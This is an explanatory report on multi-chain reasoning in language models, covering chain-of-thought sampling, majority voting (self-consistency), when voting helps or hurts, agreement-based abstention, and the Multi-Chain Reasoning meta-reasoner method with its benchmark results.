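# Multi-Chain Reasoning: Combining Several Chain-of-Thought Solutions to Answer a Question

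## Reasoning chains and the two ways of combining them

Multi-chain reasoning is a way of getting better answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The model works through the same question several times, writing out its steps each time, and a second procedure turns the attempts into a single answer. Related methods recombine reasoning from different questions, either to make new training material or to give the model a reasoning pattern to follow on a new question. Paying users already have something close to the first approach. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the results of Google's Deep Think mode to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once.

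The capitalized term Multi-Chain Reasoning (MCR) refers to a specific method from *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023). The method prompts a model to read several solutions and write a new explanation. Some papers, including *RESIN* (Meng, Parekh and Han, 2026), use the phrase for a different task, assembling several chains of retrieved evidence.

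### What a chain of thought is

A language model produces text in tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. Its developer first trains it with an automatic procedure that adjusts its parameters, usually billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token of existing text well. Later rounds of training adjust the parameters further, using selected examples or rewards for correct answers. Using the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed during inference, but each question still takes computing time.

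A chain of thought, also called a reasoning chain, trace or trajectory, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its effect with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The question followed a solved example about tennis balls. When the example gave only its answer, the model replied that the cafeteria had 27 apples. When the example also showed its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models in the study.

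The reasoning steps have to come before the answer to improve accuracy. In one control, the researchers had a model print a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and in another, they had it write its reasoning after the answer. In both cases, the model scored about the same as when it answered directly.

They also read some chains by hand. Of 50 with a wrong final answer, 46% were almost correct, apart from a calculator error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% reflected a misunderstanding of the question or became incoherent. This is a small sample from one 2022 model, but it is the basic reason for thinking that a failed chain might still be useful when combined with others. A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either, since two of 50 chains with correct answers reached them by coincidence.

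### Why one question yields different chains

At each position, a model computes a score for every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) gives the standard method, which divides each score z by a number T, the temperature, and makes each token's probability proportional to e^(z/T).

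If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. Low temperatures therefore produce nearly identical chains, while high ones produce more varied chains and, past some point, nonsense. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a single different token early on can change the rest of the solution.

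At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the top-scoring token, so repeating the question should repeat the chain. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, point out that a model therefore solves a given question at zero either every time or never. To test higher temperatures, they typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures, for four models. Nearly all questions fit one of two patterns. Some are solved at zero and become less reliable as the temperature rises, while others are never solved at zero, improve up to some best temperature, and then decline. For the second group, repeated sampling can find a correct answer that a single deterministic attempt would miss.

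In practice, a model's output can vary even without random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which some gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City". They varied because server load affects how the machine groups requests, which in turn affects how it rounds its sums. Once the team removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts matched. Such accidental variation is no substitute for sampling at a positive temperature.

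### Same question or different questions, inference or training

Most of the methods can be classified by whether the chains answer the same question (same-question merging) or different ones (cross-question recombination), and by whether the chains are combined at inference or earlier, when the training data is prepared.

Most work merges chains for the same question at inference. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, had a small model write eight solutions to a competition problem and trained another model to read all eight and write a final one. MCR and self-consistency, which returns the most frequent final answer, also belong to this group.

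Several chains for one question can also be combined to make training data. In *CoT-Evo*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected chains from several large models for a science question with a known answer. When a chain reached a wrong answer, they kept it up to the last reasonable thought and had a model continue from there, using steps and facts from another chain. They then trained a smaller model on the best resulting chain.

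Methods that start from different questions often combine the problems themselves. *MathFusion* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fuses pairs of problems, such as one about a boat that makes 4 trips a day with 12 people aboard and one about a school outing in four buses whose passenger numbers all depend on the first bus. One fused version uses the boat's two-day total, 96 people, as the number of passengers on the first bus, so solving it requires both pieces of reasoning in order. The fused problems and their solutions become extra training data.

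Finally, a system can retrieve stored reasoning to help with a new question. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) stores the steps of 3,340 solution templates in a library, links similar steps, and assembles a short template from them to guide the model on each new problem. The method is meant to shorten the chain at equal accuracy, whereas sampling eight chains uses more computation to improve accuracy.

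| | Combined at inference | Combined in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Chains for the same question | Zhao and colleagues merge eight solutions to one contest problem. | Feng and colleagues splice several models' chains into one teaching example. |
| Chains from different questions | Ahmed and colleagues build a template from a library of solved steps. | Pei and colleagues fuse two word problems into a new one. |

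### Measuring a set of chains

In this report, N is the number of chains sampled for one question, which some papers write as K or m. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) divides the usual procedure into sampling several paths and then aggregating their answers. The rule or model that combines the answers is called the aggregator.

Definitions of the aggregator's job differ on whether it must choose an existing answer. *Joint Consistency* (2026) requires the output to be one of the answers already present among the N chains, which makes aggregation a selection problem. Zhao and colleagues let the aggregator write any solution, given the question and the candidates. It may adopt one of the candidates, or correct and combine them into a new solution, a process they call synthesis.

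Two numbers describe the chains before they are combined. Single-chain accuracy, or pass@1, is the expected accuracy of one sampled chain. Oracle accuracy, or pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one of N chains is right. If one chain solves a question with probability p, then N independent chains all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the questions gives pass@N.

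Pass@k has to be computed for each problem first and then averaged across problems. On the thirty problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues sampled had a pass@1 of about 36% and a pass@8 of about 61%. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, its pass@8 would have been 97%. The actual figure is lower because the model solves some problems on most attempts and others almost never, and extra attempts at the hardest problems add little.

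Oracle accuracy (pass@N) is a measurement rather than a method, because picking the right chain requires knowing which one is right. Programming comes closest to an exception, since tests can often check each candidate. Pass@N is the upper limit for any aggregator that only selects among existing chains, but an aggregator that writes new solutions can exceed it.

### Five chains, two of them right

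The bus problem that Pei and colleagues used shows the difference. The first bus carries 12 people, the second twice as many, the third 6 fewer than the second, and the fourth 9 more than the first. The correct total is 12 + 24 + 18 + 21 = 75. Suppose a model writes five chains, all correct for the first two buses.

| Chain | Third bus | Fourth bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 21 | 75 |
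| B | 18 | 21 | 75 |
| C | 6 (subtracts from the first bus) | 21 | 63 |
| D | 6 (subtracts from the first bus) | 21 | 63 |
| E | 18 | 27 (adds to the third bus) | 81 |

A vote ends in a tie between 75 and 63, which has to be broken by an arbitrary rule. If E had made the same mistake as C and D, 63 would win. If D had made a mistake no other chain made, 75 would win with two votes out of five. The result of a vote therefore depends on how the wrong chains are spread across answers as well as on how many there are. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) based their case for voting on the hypothesis that correct reasoning agrees on a final answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

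A perfect selector returns 75 in all these variants because it needs only one correct chain. Without A and B, however, it can return only 63 or 81.

A model that reads all five chains can return 75 by checking the third bus against the wording of the question. Even without A and B, it can take the third bus from E and the fourth from C and reach 75, a total that none of the remaining chains contains. It can also combine the wrong halves, with 6 people on the third bus and 27 on the fourth, and introduce a new error by returning 69.

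In a hand-picked example from Zhao and colleagues, all eight solutions to a geometry problem were wrong, but the trained aggregator still reached the correct answer, 510. Partway through, it had favored 508, the answer from one of the candidates. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes similar hand-picked successes on longer tasks.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) ran a harsher test on sets of chains in which the majority was right. It swapped the final answers so that the majority became wrong, but left the reasoning unchanged. An aggregator trained with rewards for correct answers lost up to 64 points of accuracy, and one that was only prompted lost up to 52. The paper's own method lost between 5 and 17. An aggregator that sees every chain may therefore be doing little more than counting the final answers.

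### What combining costs

The first drawback of combining several chains is that each question takes more tokens. On the same AIME problems, one chain from the model in Zhao and colleagues' study averaged about 10,600 tokens, and one merge about 3,200. Eight chains and a merge therefore take roughly 88,000 generated tokens, more than eight times as many as a single chain. The aggregator must also read the candidates, but commercial providers typically charge two to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

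A model has to write the tokens of one chain in sequence, but separate chains can run in parallel on enough hardware, so the user waits only for the slowest chain plus the merge. At average lengths, that is about 13,800 sequential tokens, some 30% more than for one chain. The wait is somewhat longer in practice because the slowest of eight chains is longer than the average. Voting instead of merging adds almost no waiting time after the chains finish.

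Other work is done only once, before the first user asks a question. To train their aggregator, Zhao and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, or about five million chains. Pei and colleagues had a commercial model write 45,000 extra problems with solutions, and Ahmed and colleagues had to build and index their library. The amount of this work per question becomes small if the system answers enough questions. Feng and colleagues generated up to 21 chains for each training question, but the small model they trained on the result can answer a new question with one chain.

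## Voting on the final answers

Self-consistency is the simplest aggregator, since it ignores the reasoning and only counts the answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, still ranks it among the most widely used techniques for improving a model's answers at inference. For N sampled chains, Wang and colleagues write the rule as:

output = argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

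Here aᵢ is the final answer of chain i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes. The rule works only if a program can tell when two chains agree, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays. For arithmetic questions, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is".

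### From a sum over chains to a count

In one of their test questions, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? At temperature zero, the model PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

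Many chains can lead to the same answer, so the probability that a model gives answer a is a sum over all of them: P(a) = Σ P(r, a), where r runs over every possible chain. Suppose one chain ending in 40 has probability 0.10, while thirty different chains ending in 25 have probability 0.02 each. The most probable chain gives 40, but 25 has a total probability of 0.60.

There are too many possible chains to compute this sum exactly, but sampling produces each chain about as often as its probability implies. The share of sampled chains that end in 25 therefore estimates the sum for 25, and the answer with the most votes is the best guess at the most probable answer.

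Weighting each chain's vote by the chain's probability counts that probability twice, because more probable chains already turn up more often in the sample. Wang and colleagues compared voting schemes using PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A plain count of the answers scored 74.4%. Weighting each chain by its raw probability scored 59.9%, which is unsurprising because that probability is a product over all the tokens and shrinks as a chain gets longer. Correcting for length raised the score to 74.1%, because the corrected weights were nearly equal for all chains.

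Later attempts to find better weights have also failed. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, using eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain count after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

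### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four models: UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion) and PaLM (540 billion). They sampled 40 chains per question and averaged the scores over ten runs. The baseline was a single chain generated at temperature zero.

On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for the better of two GPT-3 versions. LaMDA improved from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains on commonsense questions were mostly smaller. PaLM improved from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on a set of hard school science questions.

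The variety among sampled chains accounted for much of the gain. As a control, the researchers reordered the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, had it answer at temperature zero each time, and took a vote. The vote scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for 40 sampled chains. They also found that five or ten chains gave most of the benefit.

These results come from 2022 models, which had plenty of room for improvement. PaLM got more than 40% of GSM8K problems wrong with a single attempt at each.

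### When a vote helps

When a question has only two possible answers, voting needs a model that is right more than half the time. With more possible answers, the correct one just has to be more probable than each wrong answer taken separately.

The vote between the correct answer and one wrong rival can be tracked as a running total. Each chain adds 1 if it ends in the correct answer, subtracts 1 if it ends in the rival, and otherwise adds nothing. If the correct answer is more probable than the rival by a margin γ, the total after N chains is Nγ on average. Random fluctuations in the total grow only with the square root of N, so with enough chains the total is very likely to be positive. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it is zero or negative is at most e^(−Nγ²/2).

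*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) sums this risk over all the rival answers. If there are m possible answers and the most probable one leads the runner-up by γ, the vote returns the most probable answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−Nγ²/2).

The accuracy of a vote depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed, as well as on how often the model is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, a vote over five chains is right only 32% of the time. If its wrong answers are instead spread evenly over twelve possibilities, at 5% each, the same vote is right about 65% of the time, with ties broken at random.

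The derivation does not require the most probable answer to be correct. When a wrong answer is the most probable, the same bound applies to it, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the probability of a correct vote falls to zero as N grows. Questions of this kind are called wrong-mode questions, after the mode, the statistical term for the most frequent value. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as a "mode amplifier". Voting reduces the randomness of sampling but does not correct systematic error.

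The arithmetic is simplest with two possible answers and an odd number of chains, N. If each chain is independently right with probability p, the vote is right when more than half of the chains are. The probability of this is Σ C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2. For p = 0.6 and N = 5, the terms for three, four and five correct chains are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. The last column of the table shows a test on which half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4.

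| Chains | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 | Half 0.9, half 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.972 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.991 | 0.654 |
| 15 | 0.787 | 0.213 | above 0.999 | 0.607 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

On the mixed test, accuracy rises a little, returns almost to its starting point at five chains and then falls well below it. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses an exact formula that explains the reversal. Going from N chains to N + 2 changes the accuracy on a question by

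C(N, (N+1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((N+1)/2) × (2p − 1)

Two more votes can change the result only if the current majority leads by a single vote, and the first two factors measure how often that happens. The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so adding chains either always raises accuracy on a question or always lowers it. The speed of the change depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones. Going from one chain to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the easy questions, which soon have almost nothing left to gain, and lowers accuracy by another 3.5 on the hard ones, where it keeps falling as more chains are added.

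Average accuracy with a single chain is therefore a poor guide to the effect of voting. Liu constructs five tests that all start at 75%. As the number of votes grows, accuracy stays constant on one test, falls quickly on another and climbs slowly on a third. On the fourth it dips and then recovers, and on the fifth it rises and then falls. With unlimited votes, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right, apart from exact ties.

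### Small gains on newer models

A strong model makes few errors on an easy test, so voting has little to fix. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models on benchmarks where voting had once produced large gains. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 98% with one chain, 99.2% with three, and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about fifteen times as many tokens as one. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 chains on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at around ten chains and fell slightly beyond fifteen.

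These differences are small. The Flash-Lite runs covered 250 questions, so 0.4 points is one question. Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer, so the slight decline may come from that model's choices as much as from the extra chains. The results support only the narrow conclusion that voting isn't worth fifteen times the tokens on a test where the model already answers nearly every question correctly.

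*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a similar result on the US law school admission test. Five of the eight reasoning models in the study answered 97 to 99% of 1,037 past questions correctly on the first attempt. Sampling five responses and taking the majority answer did not meaningfully change performance.

### Questions that voting makes worse

Harder tests leave more room for improvement, but they also contain more questions on which a model's most common answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. The study used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and no special training for long reasoning. For each question, Bahuguna sampled 64 chains and compared the accuracy of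 a 64-chain vote with the expected accuracy of one chain.

Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Before analyzing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third. On those questions, it did so on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

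The two findings are consistent because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one that it gets right 45% of the time can gain up to 55. Qwen's largest loss was 47 points, but a few questions gained up to 66. The share of questions harmed therefore overstates the harm from voting, because it counts a drop from 5% to zero the same as a drop from 47%. Measured by total score, voting was mildly useful on this test.

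Model size is the main limit on this result. Llama's single-chain accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and experts wrote the wrong options to look plausible. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the same general pattern over eight sets of results. When questions are sorted into five groups by difficulty, voting helps on the easy ones and makes no difference or lowers accuracy on the hard ones.

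Bahuguna could not test reasoning models, which write long chains before answering, because paid access to them exceeded the budget. Althoubi ran models directly, comparing Qwen3 models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model uses the same parameters in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning. The comparison used eight chains for each of 1,171 questions.

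Turning reasoning on made wrong answers more likely to agree. On MATH-500, two wrong chains from the smaller model gave the same answer 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. By the argument above, this should make voting less effective, because wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote.

Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the chains were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the share fell less, from 47.0% to 33.9%. On MATH-500, voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors, both for the reasoning configurations and for the others. Voting gave a wrong answer to questions that the model mostly got right at a rate of at most 0.2%.

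Bahuguna's harm rates therefore shouldn't be applied to reasoning models, although their most common answer is still wrong on some questions. Althoubi's largest model had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have, and eight chains are too few to show what happens in a very large vote. Chains from one model share its misconceptions, and this correlation limits how much any aggregation method can gain from extra samples.

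### Deciding whether to vote at all

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, asked whether a system could answer once and take a vote only when it was likely to help. They used even smaller models, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 1 billion. Each model ran in a standard version and a compressed version that stores each parameter in 4 bits. For each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500, they generated one answer at temperature zero and five sampled chains.

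They then compared the vote with the single answer on each problem. Across the eight combinations of model version and test, the vote corrected a wrong answer on 4 to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5%. The vote was more accurate by 1.5 to 7 points in seven combinations. In the eighth, compressed Qwen on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%, a difference of six problems, measured on one set of random samples.

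Much of this harm probably has a different cause from the harm on GPQA Diamond. The five chains from the standard Qwen model gave 3.8 different answers on average, and in 80 to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A win with so few votes is partly luck, so more chains might reverse it. But when the answer a model gives most often is wrong, more chains would make that answer more certain to win. The study used only five chains, so it can't separate the two causes.

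The researchers built a gate that triggers further sampling based on the single answer. The simplest version uses the average gap between the probabilities of the model's top two candidates for each token. A small gap suggests low confidence. Another version combines twelve signals, including the length of the question. The researchers measured compute in generation passes, so the average per question is 1 + 4s, where s is the share of questions that go to a five-chain vote.

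For the standard Gemma model, the gate skipped 45% of the votes, which cut the passes per question from 5 to 3.2. For compressed Qwen, it skipped 99%, effectively turning voting off. Across the four model versions, the gate saved between 36% and 79% of the passes.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on savings. The gated systems kept 98 to 99% of the accuracy of constant voting, but the lower bounds of the confidence intervals were between 76% and 86%. The researchers also chose the gate's threshold using the same problems on which they reported the results. The savings are well established for these models, which solved at most 44.5% of the problems in any combination. Yang and colleagues make no claim about larger models, other subjects or bigger votes.

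Bahuguna instead tried a gate based on agreement. It sampled eight chains, returned their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64. For both models, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of a full 64-chain vote, using 63% and 71% of the samples. The gate did not help with the wrong-mode questions, because it could not distinguish a small sample that agreed on a wrong answer from one that agreed on a right answer. Methods that adjust N to each question have the same weakness, and methods that override the majority add another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out that a small net gain can conceal many right answers turned into wrong ones.

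### Agreement as a reason to answer or abstain

The share of chains that reach the winning answer can serve as a measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that this share correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K and suggested using low agreement to detect questions the model can't answer. A system can then return no answer when agreement falls below a threshold, a procedure that *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) analyzes mathematically.

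Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared taking the majority answer from three runs of an agent with answering only when all three runs agreed. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, and here it could search for documents, retrieve one or submit a final answer. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions at a temperature of 0.7, then used these runs to calculate the results each method would give.

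| Model | One run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added between 0.1 and 2.0 points. Filtering added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, which still answered 54 to 62% of the questions, but only about one point for Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta attributes the weak results of voting to early wrong actions, such as a poor first search, that lead an agent to the same wrong answer each time.

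The gains from filtering and voting are not directly comparable, because a filtered system answers fewer and easier questions. For GPT-5, all three runs agreed on about 110 of the 200 questions, and about 97 of those answers were right. A majority vote on every question would have produced about 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Abstaining when the runs disagree therefore avoids about 27 of the 40 errors but loses about 63 correct answers. This is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences or a person can handle the remaining questions. On an exam with no penalty for guessing, voting on every question scores higher.

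Filtering can't remove an error that every run repeats. Mehta classified a question as consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of all questions were consistent but had a wrong majority answer. Some of these were scoring mistakes. Among the hardest questions, the answer was right but worded differently from the official one in roughly 30% of such cases, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

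Agreement was a less reliable sign of correctness on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected, with 50 samples for each question in a run. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model's overall error rate was 52%, so high agreement barely helped identify correct answers.

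The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when participants prompted it to reason step by step. Its majority answer was wrong 42% of the time overall, but 28% when agreement reached 80%. The larger model had no such prompt, so the comparison reflects these particular set-ups more than model size. The participants also wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the experiment on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, but they were no more accurate.

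The two models Bahuguna tested also differed in how well agreement predicted accuracy. When at least three quarters of Qwen's chains agreed, its majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 36.9% overall. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its overall accuracy. An agreement threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, and checking it requires questions with known answers.

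More capable models can make consistent mistakes too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial questions. It measured consistency across input changes that should not affect the answer, rather than across several chains sampled from the same prompt. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.80, a common threshold for accepting an answer.

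## Prompting a model to read several chains together

Multi-Chain Reasoning (MCR), by Yoran and colleagues, drops the chains' final answers, which a vote would count, and keeps their intermediate steps. It then prompts a language model to write a new answer from those steps. Like voting, it works with an existing model without extra training.

### From five chains to one explanation

MCR handles multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. For example, to find where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, a system first has to work out who he was. The model writes a sub-question, and a program uses Google to search Wikipedia for it and returns the top result. The model reads the result and answers the sub-question in a sentence. It repeats these steps until it can answer the original question. Chains had 2.2 such rounds on average.

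The system writes five chains per question, one at temperature zero (greedy decoding) and four at 0.7. A program then copies every sub-question and its answer from all five chains into one list, leaving out the retrieved text and the final answers. The model receives this list with the original question and a new prompt, and writes a short explanation followed by an answer. Yoran and colleagues call the model in this second role the meta-reasoner. The new prompt contains six to ten worked examples and an instruction to answer "Unknown" when unsure.

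Their main example is the question "Did Brad Peyton need to know about seismology?" Peyton directed *San Andreas*, a 2015 film about an earthquake, so the expected answer is yes. Two of the three chains ended in "No", so a vote returns "No". Only one chain, which had the wrong answer, included a definition of seismology. The meta-reasoner reached the correct answer with an explanation that used one fact from each chain: seismology is the study of earthquakes, *San Andreas* is a film, and Peyton is a film director.

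The list contains the model's short answers, not the Wikipedia text behind them. When the researchers used the retrieved text instead, scores fell on five of their seven question sets, by up to 6.9 points. They suspect that much of the retrieved text was irrelevant. But with only short answers, the meta-reasoner can't check a doubtful one against its source.

### MCR against a vote on the same chains

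The researchers ran their main tests with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. They used five question sets besides StrategyQA and HotpotQA. Fermi has questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given or received. QuaRTz has two-option questions, such as whether a rice field drained in winter will produce more or less. The questions in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle are about facts that depend on other facts, and those in Feverous are about whether a claim is true.

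Every method used the same chains, so differences in score come only from how each method used them. The scores are accuracy for questions with two options and word overlap with the official answer for most of the others. On Fermi, estimates get credit for being close to the right order of magnitude. The last column shows the oracle score, which takes the best of the five answers for each question.

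| Question set | One chain | Vote of five | One chain, read again | Five chains, read together (MCR) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 69.3 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 94.4 |
| Fermi | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 65.1 |
| QuaRTz | 78.3 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 94.1 |
| HotpotQA | 50.2 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 63.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 77.5 |
| Bamboogle | 64.6 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
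| Feverous | 66.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 88.0 |

MCR beat the vote on all seven sets, with gains ranging from 0.6 points on Fermi to 5.7 on HotpotQA. The smallest gains are uncertain because MCR's standard deviation between runs was 0.8 points on Fermi and 1.7 on Bamboogle, which has only 120 questions. On Fermi's official test set, the vote was 0.1 points ahead.

The model could read at most 8,001 tokens, too few for fifteen chains, so the researchers ran MCR three times on five chains each and took a vote over the three answers. This beat a plain vote over fifteen chains on every dataset, by 0.6 to 5.1 points. MCR with only five chains also beat the fifteen-chain vote on every dataset except StrategyQA, where MCR scored 73.6 and the vote scored 74.6.

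### Separating the second reading from the extra chains

MCR has two advantages over a single chain. It can draw on five chains, and the model rereads the steps in a second call before answering. To measure these advantages separately, the researchers gave the meta-reasoner only the greedy chain. The fourth column of the table shows the resulting scores.

On HotpotQA, almost all of MCR's 5.7-point gain over voting came from rereading one chain. Voting scored 51.3, rereading one chain scored 56.4, and adding the other four chains raised the score to 57.0. On Feverous, the gain came from the extra chains, which added 4.3 points after rereading one chain had lowered the score from 66.0 to 65.1. StrategyQA resembles Feverous, with 0.7 points from rereading and 3.6 from the extra chains.

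On average over the seven sets, rereading added 1.7 points to the score of a single chain, and the four extra chains added another 1.8. The reread chain beat the five-chain vote on three sets and lost to it on four. Much of a method's lead over voting may therefore come from a second look at the problem, and only a control like this can show how much comes from having several chains.

The researchers also sorted the questions by how similar MCR's explanation was to the greedy chain. When the two were very similar, MCR scored about the same as the reread chain. It had a larger lead when the explanation differed more from the greedy chain, which is where the additional chains could have made a difference.

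Yoran and colleagues repeated the experiments with Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and an open-source search tool. MCR again beat the five-chain vote on all seven sets, by 0.3 to 6.5 points. The extra chains helped less reliably, since rereading one chain beat MCR on StrategyQA (63.7 to 62.7) and 2WikiMQA (35.1 to 34.3). On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, the model gave answers such as "Unknown" or "It depends" more than 24% of the time. They conclude that reading several chains together is hard for a weaker model. But they also had to shorten the prompts because Vicuna could read only 2,048 tokens, so the model's ability may not be the only cause.

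### How often the model combines facts

The Brad Peyton example needs facts from three chains, and the researchers checked how common such cases are on StrategyQA and Fermi. Their program compared sentences by shared words and flagged an explanation if one of its sentences matched only one chain and another matched only a different chain. By this test, 20% of the explanations on StrategyQA and 25% on Fermi drew on several chains.

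The researchers read 50 of the flagged explanations from each set. Only 10% were better than every individual chain, and the other 90% paraphrased reasoning already in one chain. If the sample is typical, combining facts produced a better explanation on only 2 to 2.5% of all questions in these two sets. MCR usually appears to work by finding a good chain and restating it.

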